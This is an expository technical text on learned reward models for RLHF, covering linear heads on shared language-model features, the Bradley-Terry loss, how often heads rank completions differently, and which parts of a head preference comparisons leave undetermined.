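# Reliability of learned reward models built on shared language-model features

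## How a reward model is built from a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers of language models need this estimate because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a faithful summary. Most people can, however, pick the better of two replies, and a reward model trained on many thousands of these choices can score text that no person has read. The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT.

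The score is an estimate, and later steps depend heavily on it. If a reward model overrates long answers, a language model trained on its scores will tend to write longer ones. The score's reliability depends on how the network computes it. In the standard design, the network uses two lists of numbers, one of features of the text and one of weights on those features.

Preference-based training has three steps. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a language model generates two or more completions (responses to a prompt) and a person, or sometimes another model, marks the best one. They then fit a reward model, which scores completions, to these choices. Finally, they use the scores either to train a language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring completions, or to choose among several completions from a language model they leave unchanged.

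Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied all three steps to summarizing Reddit posts, a task where the usual automatic measure, ROUGE, correlates poorly with human judgement. Their public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Human judges preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI then applied the same steps to general instructions in its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors.

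### Backbone, last token and head

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token its layers compute a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and one last layer (the unembedding layer) converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove that last layer. What remains is the backbone. On top of it they put a head, a vector w with one weight for every number in the hidden state, and the score is the inner product of the two:

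r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the completion, and φ(x, y) is the feature vector, which is the backbone's final-layer hidden state at the last token of the text. This vector is usually a few thousand numbers long.

The choice of the last token follows from the way these models work. They run from left to right, so the hidden state at any token depends only on the text up to that point, and only the last one depends on the whole completion. In what *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes as the standard recipe, the outputs at all earlier tokens go unused, both in training and in scoring. (Lambert also covers designs that score every token or every step of a chain of reasoning. The standard one gives a single number for the whole text.)

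This architecture has barely changed in seven years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started its reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding output, and Stiennon and colleagues also added a linear head with random starting weights. *CRISP* (2026), a study of reward models for cultural propriety, uses the same formula plus a constant b, on Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/(H+1), where H is the length of the hidden state, so a typical weight is about 0.016 when H is 4,096. Training therefore starts with a head that has no information about preferences, attached to a backbone that retains what the language model has learned about text.

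A toy case with three features instead of a few thousand shows the arithmetic. Let the head be w = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and let two completions to the same prompt have these feature vectors:

- φ(x, y₁) = (2.0, 0.4, 0.3), so r(x, y₁) = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2
- φ(x, y₂) = (1.0, 0.9, 0.3), so r(x, y₂) = 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.2

The reward model ranks y₁ above y₂, by a margin of 1.0.

### From comparisons to a loss

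Comparisons contain no scores, only choices, and so the fitting step needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divides top and bottom by exp(rᵢ), the probability becomes

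P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of one half. The difference of 1.0 in the toy case gives 0.731, so the reward model predicts that a judge will pick y₁ about 73 times in 100.

Training then looks for the backbone and head under which the observed choices are most probable. For a single comparison with preferred completion y_c and rejected completion y_r, the quantity to minimise is

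loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

If the judge picked y₁, the loss on the toy comparison is −log 0.731 = 0.31. If the judge picked y₂, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the margin or reverse it. For the head, each such adjustment is a multiple of the difference between the two feature vectors.

The model must allow for some noise because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry assumes that all disagreement comes from closeness in quality, so labelers split more often when two scores are closer. Labelers would also split if they wanted different things from an answer, and a model with one score per completion cannot separate these two causes.

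The InstructGPT team also found that the grouping of comparisons matters. Its labelers ranked 4 to 9 completions per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each completion appeared in several heavily correlated comparisons. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this and took less compute, because the network processed each completion only once.

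The loss contains the two scores only through their difference, and a good deal follows from that. Add any constant c(x) to the scores of all completions to a prompt, and the difference is

(r(x, y_c) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_r) + c(x)) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

The constant b in *CRISP*'s formula adds the same amount to both completions' rewards, so it cancels and changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss. Features with the same value for both completions also cancel. In the toy case, the third feature has the largest weight, 2.0, but doesn't affect the comparison because its value is 0.3 for both completions. If Δ is the feature difference φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r), the preference probability is σ(w · Δ). With Δ = (1.0, −0.5, 0), this is σ(0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = σ(1.0), as before.

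Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the scale open, and developers set it by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with their reference summaries. The open zero point also means that scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Hong and colleagues describe the reward model as, in effect, a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with all of them sharing one set of network parameters. If an answer to a coding question scores 1.2 and a poem written for another prompt scores 0.2, that is no evidence that the code is better than the poem. Unlike the zero point, the size of the scale affects the loss. Doubling all scores keeps every ranking in place but moves the toy probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

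### What two reward models share

Developers often want more than one reward model, for example to learn different people's preferences or to see where two estimates differ. People loosely describe these models as "sharing a backbone", which can mean any of three arrangements with quite different consequences.

With a frozen backbone, the developer fixes φ once and fits several heads to it. Every head receives the same feature vector for a given text, so the gap between two heads' scores is (w₁ − w₂) · φ(x, y). Theorists favour this arrangement because it turns reward learning into a problem about vectors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ from a pretrained model without its last layer and hold it fixed. They note that InstructGPT's features could keep changing during reward training and that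 they fix φ to simplify the analysis.

A developer can also train one backbone jointly with several heads. The losses from all the heads then change the features during training, so adding or dropping a head changes the features available to the others. The trained heads still share one backbone, so the subtraction above holds exactly. In a similar setup, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, added a reward head to a 551-million-parameter language model and trained it together with the ordinary language-modelling head. Their two heads do different jobs, and their preferred version passes the hidden state through a small extra network before the reward weights, but several reward heads could share one backbone in the same way.

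Separate fine-tunings of one pretrained model each update the whole network, so each resulting reward model has its own backbone and its own φ. OpenAI trained five such models to test how well InstructGPT's preferences carry over between labelers. Each learned from four of five groups of labelers, and the models predicted the choices of held-out groups with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. One can compare the scores of such models but not subtract their heads, because the seventeenth number in one model's feature vector need not measure the same thing as the seventeenth in another's. Their features may well stay similar after a short fine-tuning, but nothing in the procedure keeps them equal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also points out that using a group of separate runs requires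 training and storing several large models.

*CRISP* and Duan and colleagues both fine-tune the backbone and head together, which is common practice. Treating the backbone as frozen is still useful for studying such models, because any reward model's features are fixed once training stops. We can then ask how a different head on those same features would have scored the same completions.

### True reward, proxy reward and two ways to use a score

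The true reward is the quality the designer wants. The proxy reward is the learned score used in its place during selection or training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) write the true reward as r* and the learned one as r̂, and treat r* as unknown to the learner. An experiment to measure the gap between the two still needs some version of r*, and researchers use three substitutes.

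A larger reward model is the most convenient source of preference labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) follow a 2023 design by Gao and colleagues and replace the human annotator with a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gold model can grade any number of completions at little cost. But its faults count as truth in such an experiment, so the results measure how closely a small model recovers a larger model's preferences, and only indirectly how closely it would recover human preferences.

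Human judgement is closer to the real target, but it is expensive and noisy. In the summarisation work, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Yu and colleagues instead set the true reward to 1 if a completion reaches the right answer to a benchmark question and 0 if it does not. This is about as clean as a stand-in can be, but it works only for questions with checkable answers and measures nothing about a completion except its answer.

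Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a proxy. The language model independently generates n completions for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the completion with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1, this is ordinary sampling. The language model's weights don't change, and all the extra computation happens when the system answers a prompt. Yu and colleagues use values of n up to 512.

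The other way is to train the policy itself, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from, the reference model. The policy π maximises

average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own completions of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. A completion that the new policy makes 7.4 times as likely as the reference model did has a log ratio of 2 and so costs 2β, and the developer chooses β. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Some work, including that of Aouad and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a fixed budget that the divergence may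 not exceed.

### The linearity assumption

The proxy reward is linear in the features by construction, because its last step is an inner product with a head, ŵ. The true reward may not be, so writing it as r*(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y), for some ideal head w*, is a modelling assumption. Tests of this assumption come later in the text. It is a common one. Zhu and colleagues build their theory on it, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes linear rewards over known features as a widely adopted choice. The paper's example is traffic control, where an engineer picked features such as commute time and the distance between vehicles because they matter. A language model's hidden state instead consists of thousands of numbers learned through next-token prediction, and no one chose them to line up with what people value.

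The theorem in *From Curiosity to Caution* assumes a linear true reward, which Yu and colleagues call a simplified setting. The paper's experiments use right-or-wrong correctness, which a linear score can reproduce only if the backbone already encodes correctness along some direction. When the true reward is linear, the proxy's error on a comparison is (ŵ − w*) · Δ, where ŵ and w* are the learned and true weight vectors and Δ is the difference between the two completions' features. The error on each pair therefore depends on how their features differ along the single direction ŵ − w*.

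## When two heads on the same features rank completions differently

The true head w* and the learned head ŵ both compute a linear reward from the same backbone features φ(x, y) of a prompt x and completion y. For two completions y₁ and y₂, let Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The true reward is higher for y₁ when w* · Δ is positive, and the proxy reward is higher for y₁ when ŵ · Δ is positive. The heads therefore rank the completions in opposite orders exactly when w* · Δ and ŵ · Δ have opposite signs.

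Because only the signs count, a head's scale does not affect its rankings. Public reward models differ widely in scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, reports average score gaps between paired answers of 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

Two features are enough to show the geometry. Let w* = (1, 0) and ŵ = (1, 0.5). The true reward depends only on the first feature, which we can think of as accuracy. The learned head also gives half a point per unit of the second, which we can think of as length. (A real backbone's features have no such names.) The two score gaps are

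w* · Δ = Δ₁ and ŵ · Δ = Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂.

The two heads rank a pair of answers differently when the length difference Δ₂ has the opposite sign from the accuracy difference Δ₁ and is more than twice as large in magnitude. For example, if one answer is one unit more accurate but the other is more than two units longer, the learned head gives the longer answer the higher score.

With Δ₁ on the horizontal axis and Δ₂ on the vertical, the true head gives a tie along the vertical axis. The learned head gives a tie along the line Δ₂ = −2Δ₁, which runs steeply from upper left to lower right. These lines cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges. The heads agree in the wide wedges on the left and right and disagree in the narrow ones at the top and bottom. Each tie line is perpendicular to its head, so the angle of each narrow wedge equals the angle between the heads, 26.6 degrees.

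### Four completions, two rankings

Here are four completions to one prompt with their scores under both heads.

| Completion | Features | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, −1.0) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The true ranking is A, B, C, D and the learned ranking is B, A, D, C, so two of the six pairs change order, A with B and C with D. A minus B is (0.5, −2.0) and C minus D is (0.5, −1.5). In both, the second number has the opposite sign to the first and is more than twice its size. A minus D is (1.5, −2.5), where the second number is only about 1.7 times the size of the first, and that pair keeps its order.

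A head can be wrong by some amount without changing how it ranks a given set of completions. Suppose we start at w* and gradually raise the second weight from zero to the learned head's 0.5. The ranking stays the same until the weight reaches 0.25, where A and B tie and then swap. C and D swap at 0.33, which gives the learned ranking. The next swap, between A and D, would not come until 0.6.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely the two heads' rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of completions that the heads rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for complete reversal. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

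### The disagreement rate for Gaussian features

Four hand-picked completions give no idea how often two heads disagree in general. That depends on which completions the language model generates. Suppose it generates them independently and their feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the matrix of the features' variances and covariances across completions to the prompt. The difference Δ between two completions is then also Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance 2Σ. The score gaps w* · Δ and ŵ · Δ have correlation

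ρ = w*ᵀΣŵ / √(w*ᵀΣw* · ŵᵀΣŵ),

where the factor 2 has cancelled. This is the head correlation, and it is also the correlation between the two heads' scores across single completions to the prompt.

Now divide each score gap by its standard deviation, which changes no signs. The first becomes a standard normal variable z₁. The second becomes ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂, where z₂ is another standard normal variable, independent of the first. The point (z₁, z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two gaps are its inner products with the unit vectors (1, 0) and (ρ, √(1 − ρ²)), and the angle between these vectors is arccos(ρ). As in the drawing, the signs differ in two opposite wedges, each with that opening, out of a full turn of 2π. Hence

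P(the heads disagree on a pair) = 2 arccos(ρ) / 2π = arccos(ρ)/π.

The two heads disagree on each pair of independently generated completions with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the expected Kendall correlation between their rankings is 1 − 2·arccos(ρ)/π for a set of any size.

The heads disagree more often than most people would guess from the correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9 they reverse about 14% of pairs, and the expected Kendall correlation is 0.71. At ρ = 0.5 they reverse a third, and at ρ = 0 half, as two unrelated rankings would. The rate falls slowly as ρ approaches 1, because arccos(ρ) is then close to √(2(1 − ρ)), so cutting disagreement tenfold requires shrinking 1 − ρ a hundredfold. At ρ = 0.999 the heads still reverse 1.4% of pairs.

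The formula holds whenever the two score gaps are jointly Gaussian, even if the features are not, and more generally when the gaps' joint distribution has elliptical contours centred on zero. But it can fail badly when completions fall into clusters. Suppose half the completions to a prompt are refusals and half are answers, and both heads score the answers far higher. Within each group, let the two heads' scores be unrelated. If the groups are far enough apart that ρ across all completions is 0.99, the formula predicts 4.5% disagreement. However, half of all pairs come from the same group, and the heads disagree on half of those, so the actual rate is 25%.

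### Why the angle between heads misleads

How differently two heads rank completions depends on the angle between their weight vectors after each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, because a weight on a feature that hardly varies has hardly any effect on the scores. The angle between the original weight vectors can be calculated without generating any completions, but it is a poor guide to the rankings. In the running example, the heads stay fixed at w* = (1, 0) and ŵ = (1, 0.5), 26.6 degrees apart. The table changes only the variances of the two features, which are uncorrelated.

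| Feature variances | ŵ after rescaling | Angle after rescaling | ρ | Pairs reversed | Expected Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01) | (1, 0.05) | 2.9° | 0.999 | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 26.6° | 0.894 | 14.8% | 0.70 |
| (1, 16) | (1, 2) | 63.4° | 0.447 | 35.2% | 0.30 |

The learned head makes the same mistake in all three rows. It looks almost perfect when a developer tests it on answers of nearly equal length, but it reverses more than a third of the pairs on prompts where answer length varies widely. A reward model's accuracy on a test set therefore depends on the variety of completions in that set as well as the quality of the head.

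Correlation between features makes the plain angle an even worse guide to how often two heads agree. If the variances stay at (1, 16) but the two features have a correlation of −0.9, so that longer answers tend to be less accurate, ρ falls to −0.68. The heads then rank 74% of pairs in opposite orders, although they are still only 26.6 degrees apart. Conversely, the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle and use different features, but if those features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the scores, and the heads agree on about 86% of pairs.

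### How far shared features limit disagreement

Two heads can use the same backbone features and still rank every pair of completions in opposite order, as w* and −w* do. Counting all the rankings that different heads can produce is more informative than this single example.

Cover (1967) solved this counting problem in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*. His example was an art judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of their d numerical attributes. The problem is the same for a reward model, with completions as the paintings, features as the attributes, and the head as the judge's weights.

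He considers the space of possible heads. For each pair of completions, the heads that give both the same score form a flat surface through the origin (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), perpendicular to the pair's feature difference. Together, these surfaces cut the space into cones. Heads within one cone produce the same ranking, and crossing a surface reverses the order of its pair. For A, B, C and D above, the six pairs give six lines, which cut the plane into 12 wedges, so heads can produce only 12 of the 4! = 24 conceivable rankings.

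For higher dimensions, Cover derived a recurrence. If Q(n, d) is the number of rankings that heads can produce for n completions with d features, then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1),

with Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. A new completion adds n new surfaces, one for its tie with each old completion, and each new surface splits Q(n, d − 1) of the existing cones in two. The count assumes points in general position, which rules out accidents such as three points on a line. Apart from that, it does not depend on where the points lie.

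Smith (2014) rediscovered the result and tabulated it for many values of n and d. For ten completions, which have 3,628,800 conceivable rankings, his values give the following.

| Features | Rankings that some head produces | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

With two or three features, sharing them is a severe restriction. With nine, it is none at all for ten completions, and real reward models have thousands. The general rule is that if there are no more than d + 1 completions and their feature vectors are affinely independent, some head produces any ranking one cares to name. Affine independence means that the differences between the first feature vector and each of the others are linearly independent. To build the head, choose any scores s₁, …, sₙ in the desired order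 and require

w · (φᵢ − φ₁) = sᵢ − s₁ for i = 2, …, n.

These n − 1 independent linear equations in d unknown weights always have a solution when n − 1 ≤ d, so a head can reproduce the exact gaps between the scores as well as their order.

The Skywork model that *reward-lens* examines has 4,096 features, so the limit is 4,097 completions to one prompt. Yu and colleagues used up to 512 completions in their best-of-n experiments. The argument extends to several prompts as long as all the feature differences remain independent. With ten completions per prompt, each prompt adds nine equations, so one head with 4,096 weights can match any chosen rankings on 455 prompts at once.

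That only describes which heads exist. Training might never find such a head, and some of these heads would need huge weights on features that barely vary. If the feature vectors lie close to a space of much lower dimension, the practical limit is also tighter. Shared features alone don't guarantee any agreement between two heads, because these restrictions come from the training procedure or the distribution of the features, and they have to be measured.

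Some completions cannot come strictly first under any head. Add a fifth completion E to the four above, with features (1.25, 0.375), the average of the other four. Under any head, E's score is the average of the other four scores, so E can never come strictly first. The same holds for any completion whose feature vector is a weighted average of the others'. A completion can come strictly first under some head only if it is a vertex of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the feature vectors, and every vertex comes first under some head. Cover gives the example of four points, one of them inside the triangle formed by the other three. No head can rank the inner point first or last, although heads still produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In best-of-n, some completions could therefore never win, whatever the head. With thousands of features the restriction seldom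 matters, because affinely independent points are all vertices.

### Disagreement in released reward models

ArmoRM comes close to the setting of this theory because it has 19 heads on one frozen backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took the backbone of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, saved its features, and used ordinary linear regression on a CPU to fit the heads to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, instead of to comparisons. A small second network sets each head's weight in the final score based on the prompt.

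A weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head, so ArmoRM ranks the completions to any one prompt with a single head, which changes from prompt to prompt. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model card by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives the example of a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The two largest coefficients by magnitude are 0.199 on code complexity, although the request does not involve code, and −0.109 on verbosity.

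The negative coefficient comes from a correction for verbosity. Most of the 19 scores correlated highly with the verbosity score, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They chose each multiple to bring the rank correlation to zero on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. As the running example suggests, the correlation may not stay zero on completions whose features vary in other ways.

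In an unreviewed write-up, an independent analyst scored 1,600 responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset, hh-rlhf, with all 19 heads and computed Spearman's rank correlation for all 171 pairs of heads. Spearman's measure is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, and its values are not directly comparable with Kendall's. The average absolute correlation was 0.45, and 25 pairs exceeded 0.7 in absolute value. The heads labelled helpfulness and correctness had the highest, at 0.94. If the scores were Gaussian, two heads with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 would rank about 10% of response pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 25% at 0.7 and 34% at 0.45.

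The same analysis found the 19 weight vectors close to perpendicular. The angles between them accounted for only 28% of the variation in the score correlations. Heads with nearly perpendicular weight vectors thus produce strongly related scores, as the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) did on correlated features.

Several of the analyst's labels, among them "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", do not appear in the list of 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues published with the model, so the figures that ignore the labels are safer than any claim about a named pair. The sample has only two responses for each of 800 prompts, and the analyst pooled them all. A pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between completions to the same prompt, and only differences between completions affect a ranking. If hostile prompts lower every head's scores, for instance, the heads will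 correlate even when they disagree about which reply to a hostile prompt is better. Since the developers fitted the heads to different qualities, disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. The sample can show that heads on one real backbone range from near-duplicates to weakly related, but it can't show how often they rank two completions to the same prompt differently.

Comparing how reward models rank completions requires many completions per prompt. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model to generate ten responses to each of 300 prompts from hh-rlhf, then ranked the responses with three public reward models. For each prompt, they counted how many of the 45 response pairs two models ranked in opposite orders (the Kendall distance). They also checked how often two models chose the same best response.

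| Reward models compared | Average Kendall distance | Pairs reversed | Same best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen | 18.13 | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama | 13.95 | 31.0% | 35.7% |

Two random rankings would reverse 50% of pairs and share a best response 10% of the time, so UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen are closer to chance than to full agreement. Under the Gaussian formula, their reversal rate corresponds to a score correlation of about 0.30, and the rate for UltraRM and Skywork-Llama corresponds to about 0.56. The comparison does not include the third pair, the two Skywork models.

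This is strong evidence that widely used reward models order the same responses very differently. It is much weaker evidence about heads, because the models have separate backbones and were trained on different preference datasets. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to those datasets and their annotators, which is plausible, but the models they compare differ in both backbone and data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It also has no human ranking of the ten responses, so it can't show which model is wrong when two disagree. Scoring the same ten responses per prompt with ArmoRM's 19 heads would hold the backbone fixed and directly show how the heads' scores correlate within each prompt.

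## What preference comparisons fix about the head and what they leave open

Training on comparisons seldom recovers the true head, even when the true reward is exactly linear in the backbone's features. Suppose the backbone is frozen, some head w* gives the true reward, and labelers choose between two completions with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(w* · Δ), where Δ is the difference between the completions' feature vectors. Even under these generous assumptions, the learned head ŵ can be badly wrong, because each comparison provides information about w* only along the direction of its own Δ.

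### The update from one comparison

With Δ taken as preferred minus rejected, the loss on one comparison is −log σ(w · Δ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and z = w · Δ changes with w at the rate Δ, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(w · Δ))Δ. Gradient descent steps against the gradient. With learning rate η, the update is

w ← w + η(1 − σ(w · Δ))Δ.

The factor 1 − σ(w · Δ) is the probability the current head gives to the choice the labeler did not make. When the margin is wide, this factor is close to 0 if the head ranks the pair correctly and close to 1 if it ranks the pair wrongly.

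In the toy case with w = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and Δ = (1.0, −0.5, 0), the head assigns probability 0.731 to the labeler picking y₁. If the labeler picks y₁, the update adds η times (0.269, −0.134, 0) to w. If the labeler picks y₂, Δ changes sign and the update adds η times (−0.731, 0.366, 0), which is almost three times as large and in the opposite direction. The third weight stays at 2.0 in both cases because the third entry of Δ is 0.

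### Directions that no comparison touches

Every update is a multiple of some training difference. After any number of steps, the learned head is therefore its random starting value w₀ plus a weighted sum of the differences Δ₁, …, Δₙ. Now take a direction u orthogonal to all of them. Since u · Δᵢ = 0 for every i,

u · ŵ = u · w₀.

Along u, the head finishes training with exactly the value it drew at random before training began.

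A head with 4,096 weights and 1,000 comparisons has at least 3,096 independent directions in which training leaves the weights unchanged. At this size, the starting weights that Hong and colleagues describe have a standard deviation of about 1/64. If the feature difference of a new pair has a part of length L outside the training directions, the unchanged part of the weights adds random noise with standard deviation L/64 to the score gap. At L = 64, a difference of about one unit in each of the 4,096 features, the noise is as large as the margin in the toy case.

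Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls the untouched part of the head towards zero. That removes the noise, but giving those directions no weight is also a guess. The widely used Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, so its steps can leave the span of the differences and shift the head along the untouched directions. The loss is still flat along those directions, so the comparisons do not determine where the head ends up along them.

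Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions fit a given kind of data equally well, even with infinitely many observations. By its criterion, the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in that use. For example, the weight on a feature that records only the topic of the prompt keeps its random value but cancels from every comparison.

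A feature might record whether an answer is in verse. If no training comparison contains verse, the feature's weight keeps its random initial value, which doesn't affect how well the head ranks prose answers. Once a language model starts to produce verse, that weight affects every ranking that includes a poem. Whether an untrained weight matters therefore depends on completions that may not exist when the developer trains the head, and collecting more comparisons without verse doesn't help.

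### When many heads fit every comparison

If there are fewer comparisons than features and the feature differences are linearly independent, the equations that earlier gave a head for any chosen ranking also give one that fits every training label, even if the labels are random. So in this case, perfect accuracy on the training comparisons is no evidence that the head is right.

Such data are linearly separable, meaning that at least one head w has w · Δᵢ > 0 for all i. If one head satisfies this condition, many others do too. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some directions that fit the data generalise well and others do not, so the outcome depends on which one the optimiser reaches.

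For plain gradient descent there is an exact answer. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite head, because doubling a head that fits every comparison always lowers the loss further. The head grows without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that its direction nevertheless settles down, from any starting point and for any sufficiently small learning rate. It converges to the direction of the maximum-margin head, the solution of

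minimise ‖w‖² subject to w · Δᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

Among all heads of a given length, this one makes the smallest margin on any training comparison as large as possible. This is because once all margins are large, the factor 1 − σ(w · Δᵢ) in the update rule is close to exp(−w · Δᵢ). That value falls so fast as the margin grows that only the comparisons with the smallest margins still move the head. In the limit, the head is a weighted sum of the differences Δᵢ from those few comparisons.

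A single comparison can produce a faulty head even when the labeler makes no mistake. Let accuracy and length again be the two features, with w* = (1, 0), so the labeler does not care about length. Suppose the labeler preferred an answer that was one unit more accurate and half a unit longer, so Δ = (1, 0.5). The maximum-margin head is (0.8, 0.4), which points in the same direction as (1, 0.5), the faulty head in the earlier examples. It rewards length only because the preferred answer happened to be longer. A second comparison with Δ = (1, −0.5) would fix this completely, since the maximum-margin head for both comparisons is (1, 0).

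Convergence to this direction is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically falls only like 1/log t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes late training as mostly increasing the norm of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. The untouched part of the head keeps its size, so it loses influence only as the rest grows. A reward model that trains for one or two passes over its data stops long before the limit. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that optimisers such as Adam favour other directions.

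How far this applies to a real reward model depends on the data. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes the other case, in which the loss is strongly convex and gradient descent converges to a single finite head. Tens of thousands of comparisons with ordinary labeler disagreement almost certainly fall into this case, because a head on a frozen backbone with 4,096 features cannot fit them all. A few hundred comparisons from one user, on the same backbone, are probably separable.

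### How accurate the head is in each direction

Even when there are enough comparisons to determine a finite head, the head's accuracy varies greatly by direction. The relevant quantity is the second-moment matrix of the training differences, Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. For a unit vector u, uᵀΣ_D u is the average squared difference between the compared completions along u.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned head satisfies

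(ŵ − w*)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)(ŵ − w*) ≤ C² · [ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the length of the head, and C a constant. The small positive number λ accounts for directions in which the training pairs never differ. Without the λ term, the left side is the average of ((ŵ − w*) · Δᵢ)² over the training comparisons, so the theorem bounds the head's error in score gaps on pairs like those it was trained on. The bound places w* in an ellipsoid around ŵ that is narrow in directions where Σ_D is large and long in directions where it is small.

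The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the theorem allows. The slope is 1/4 at a margin of 0 but only about 1/150 at a margin of 5, where labelers nearly always make the same choice and each label adds little. The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features and 80,000 comparisons, √(d/n)/γ is at least 0.9, about the size of the toy margin, even before multiplying by C. The typical error is probably much smaller, because the proof counts every feature in full and features that barely vary contribute less.

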